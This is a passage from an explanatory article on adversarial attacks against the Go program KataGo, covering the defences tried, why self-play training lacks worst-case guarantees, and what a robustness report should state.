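The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the retrained attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move. But many of the attacks needed relatively little computing power. The gift attack took 6% of the computing power used to train the network, and the separately trained attacker took less than 5%.

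The nine-round defence also shows that testing with a single attacker can be misleading. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games and had stopped improving. A tester with no other attacker might have called the program safe. But the last attacker of the series won 42% of games against the same program, even though the program used 16 times as much search.

Three of the nine attackers in the series did badly against the versions of KataGo they trained on, which made those versions look stronger than the final one. The last attacker beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three attackers had become stuck on poor strategies.

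The gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, exploits a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. But the rule so rarely affects the best move that training put little pressure on the network to learn when it matters.

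### Where the Go case stands now

In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known flaws of programs trained by self-play. Since the 2024 experiments, KataGo's developers have added strong new networks, in March and April 2026, and later released networks that use transformers. A notice from the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

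The win rates in the table don't apply to the 2026 networks. Switching to transformers doesn't guarantee robustness either, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to a cyclic attack. Measuring how exploitable the 2026 networks are would require training attackers against them. KataGo's published ratings can't replace that test because they come from games between KataGo networks, which the developers warn may inflate the ratings slightly.

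A human has also beaten KataGo since then, with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match 2–1 in July 2026. He had studied the program for months, and won the deciding game by playing calmly for territory. Shin said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with that head start. Three games are also too few to show that he would, since two wins in three are compatible with any true win rate from 9% to 99%.

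### Why self-play lacks the guarantee of the exact game

In theory, the exact method minimax-Q finds a policy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo also trains against an opponent that tries to win, but it lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Several differences between minimax-Q and KataGo's self-play help explain this loss.

A good result in self-play doesn't show that a policy is safe. Two copies of the same policy break even in any symmetric game, however bad the policy is. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock draws every round against its copy and loses every round to a player that always chooses paper. Self-play trains a policy to beat its current copy, but it stops correcting a mistake if the copy never exploits it.

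Minimax-Q also has to try every combination of actions in every state repeatedly. Self-play visits only the positions that two similar players reach. Large rings of stones are rare in such games, so KataGo's network has few examples from which to learn to evaluate them. An attacker can steer every game towards a ring.

Robust value iteration guarantees a policy within 0.18 of the best worst-case return when γ = 0.9 and every value is within 0.01 of the truth. A similar guarantee holds for games in which the players take turns, but it depends on the largest error in any position, whereas training a neural network reduces the average error over the positions in its training data. If the network is wrong by 1 in one position out of 10,000, its average error rises by only 0.0001, but the guarantee weakens from 0.18 to 18. Search can correct some errors by looking further ahead, but it uses the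 same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and it may stop before a ring is captured because the capture can take many moves.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, because changing the type of network didn't remove it. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The nine-round defence added attackers to the training, but all nine used variations of the cyclic attack, and KataGo learned to resist each variation without learning the general principle. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from.

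Other ways of training may come closer to the guarantee. *GARIP* compares several of them on a two-player coin-collecting game by training a new attacker against each frozen policy. The attacker's average return was −11.29 against the paper's own method and −11.07 against the earlier R-NaD. Both methods keep the policy close to a reference policy that changes during training. The attacker's return was 7.83 against a method with a fixed reference policy.

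But in the paper's board-game tests, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and the new attacker won only 25% of games against it. *GARIP* attributes the difference to whether a game leads learners to cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play is therefore not always fragile, and only testing can show whether it is in a particular game.

### What a robustness report should state

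- The score without disturbance, with the number of runs.
- The distribution of random faults, the number of independent runs, the number of failures and the 95% limit.
- The range of each parameter on the grid, with both the average and the worst-case score, and a second measurement at the worst point.
- The kinds of fault that the designers kept out of training and tuning.
- What the attacker could see and change, how many attackers the testers trained, and how much computing power they used compared with the policy's own training.
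- How well the same attack method works against an unprotected policy.
- The number of training runs behind each score, and the spread between them.
- The exact version of the policy in the test, because a result for one version doesn't cover the next.
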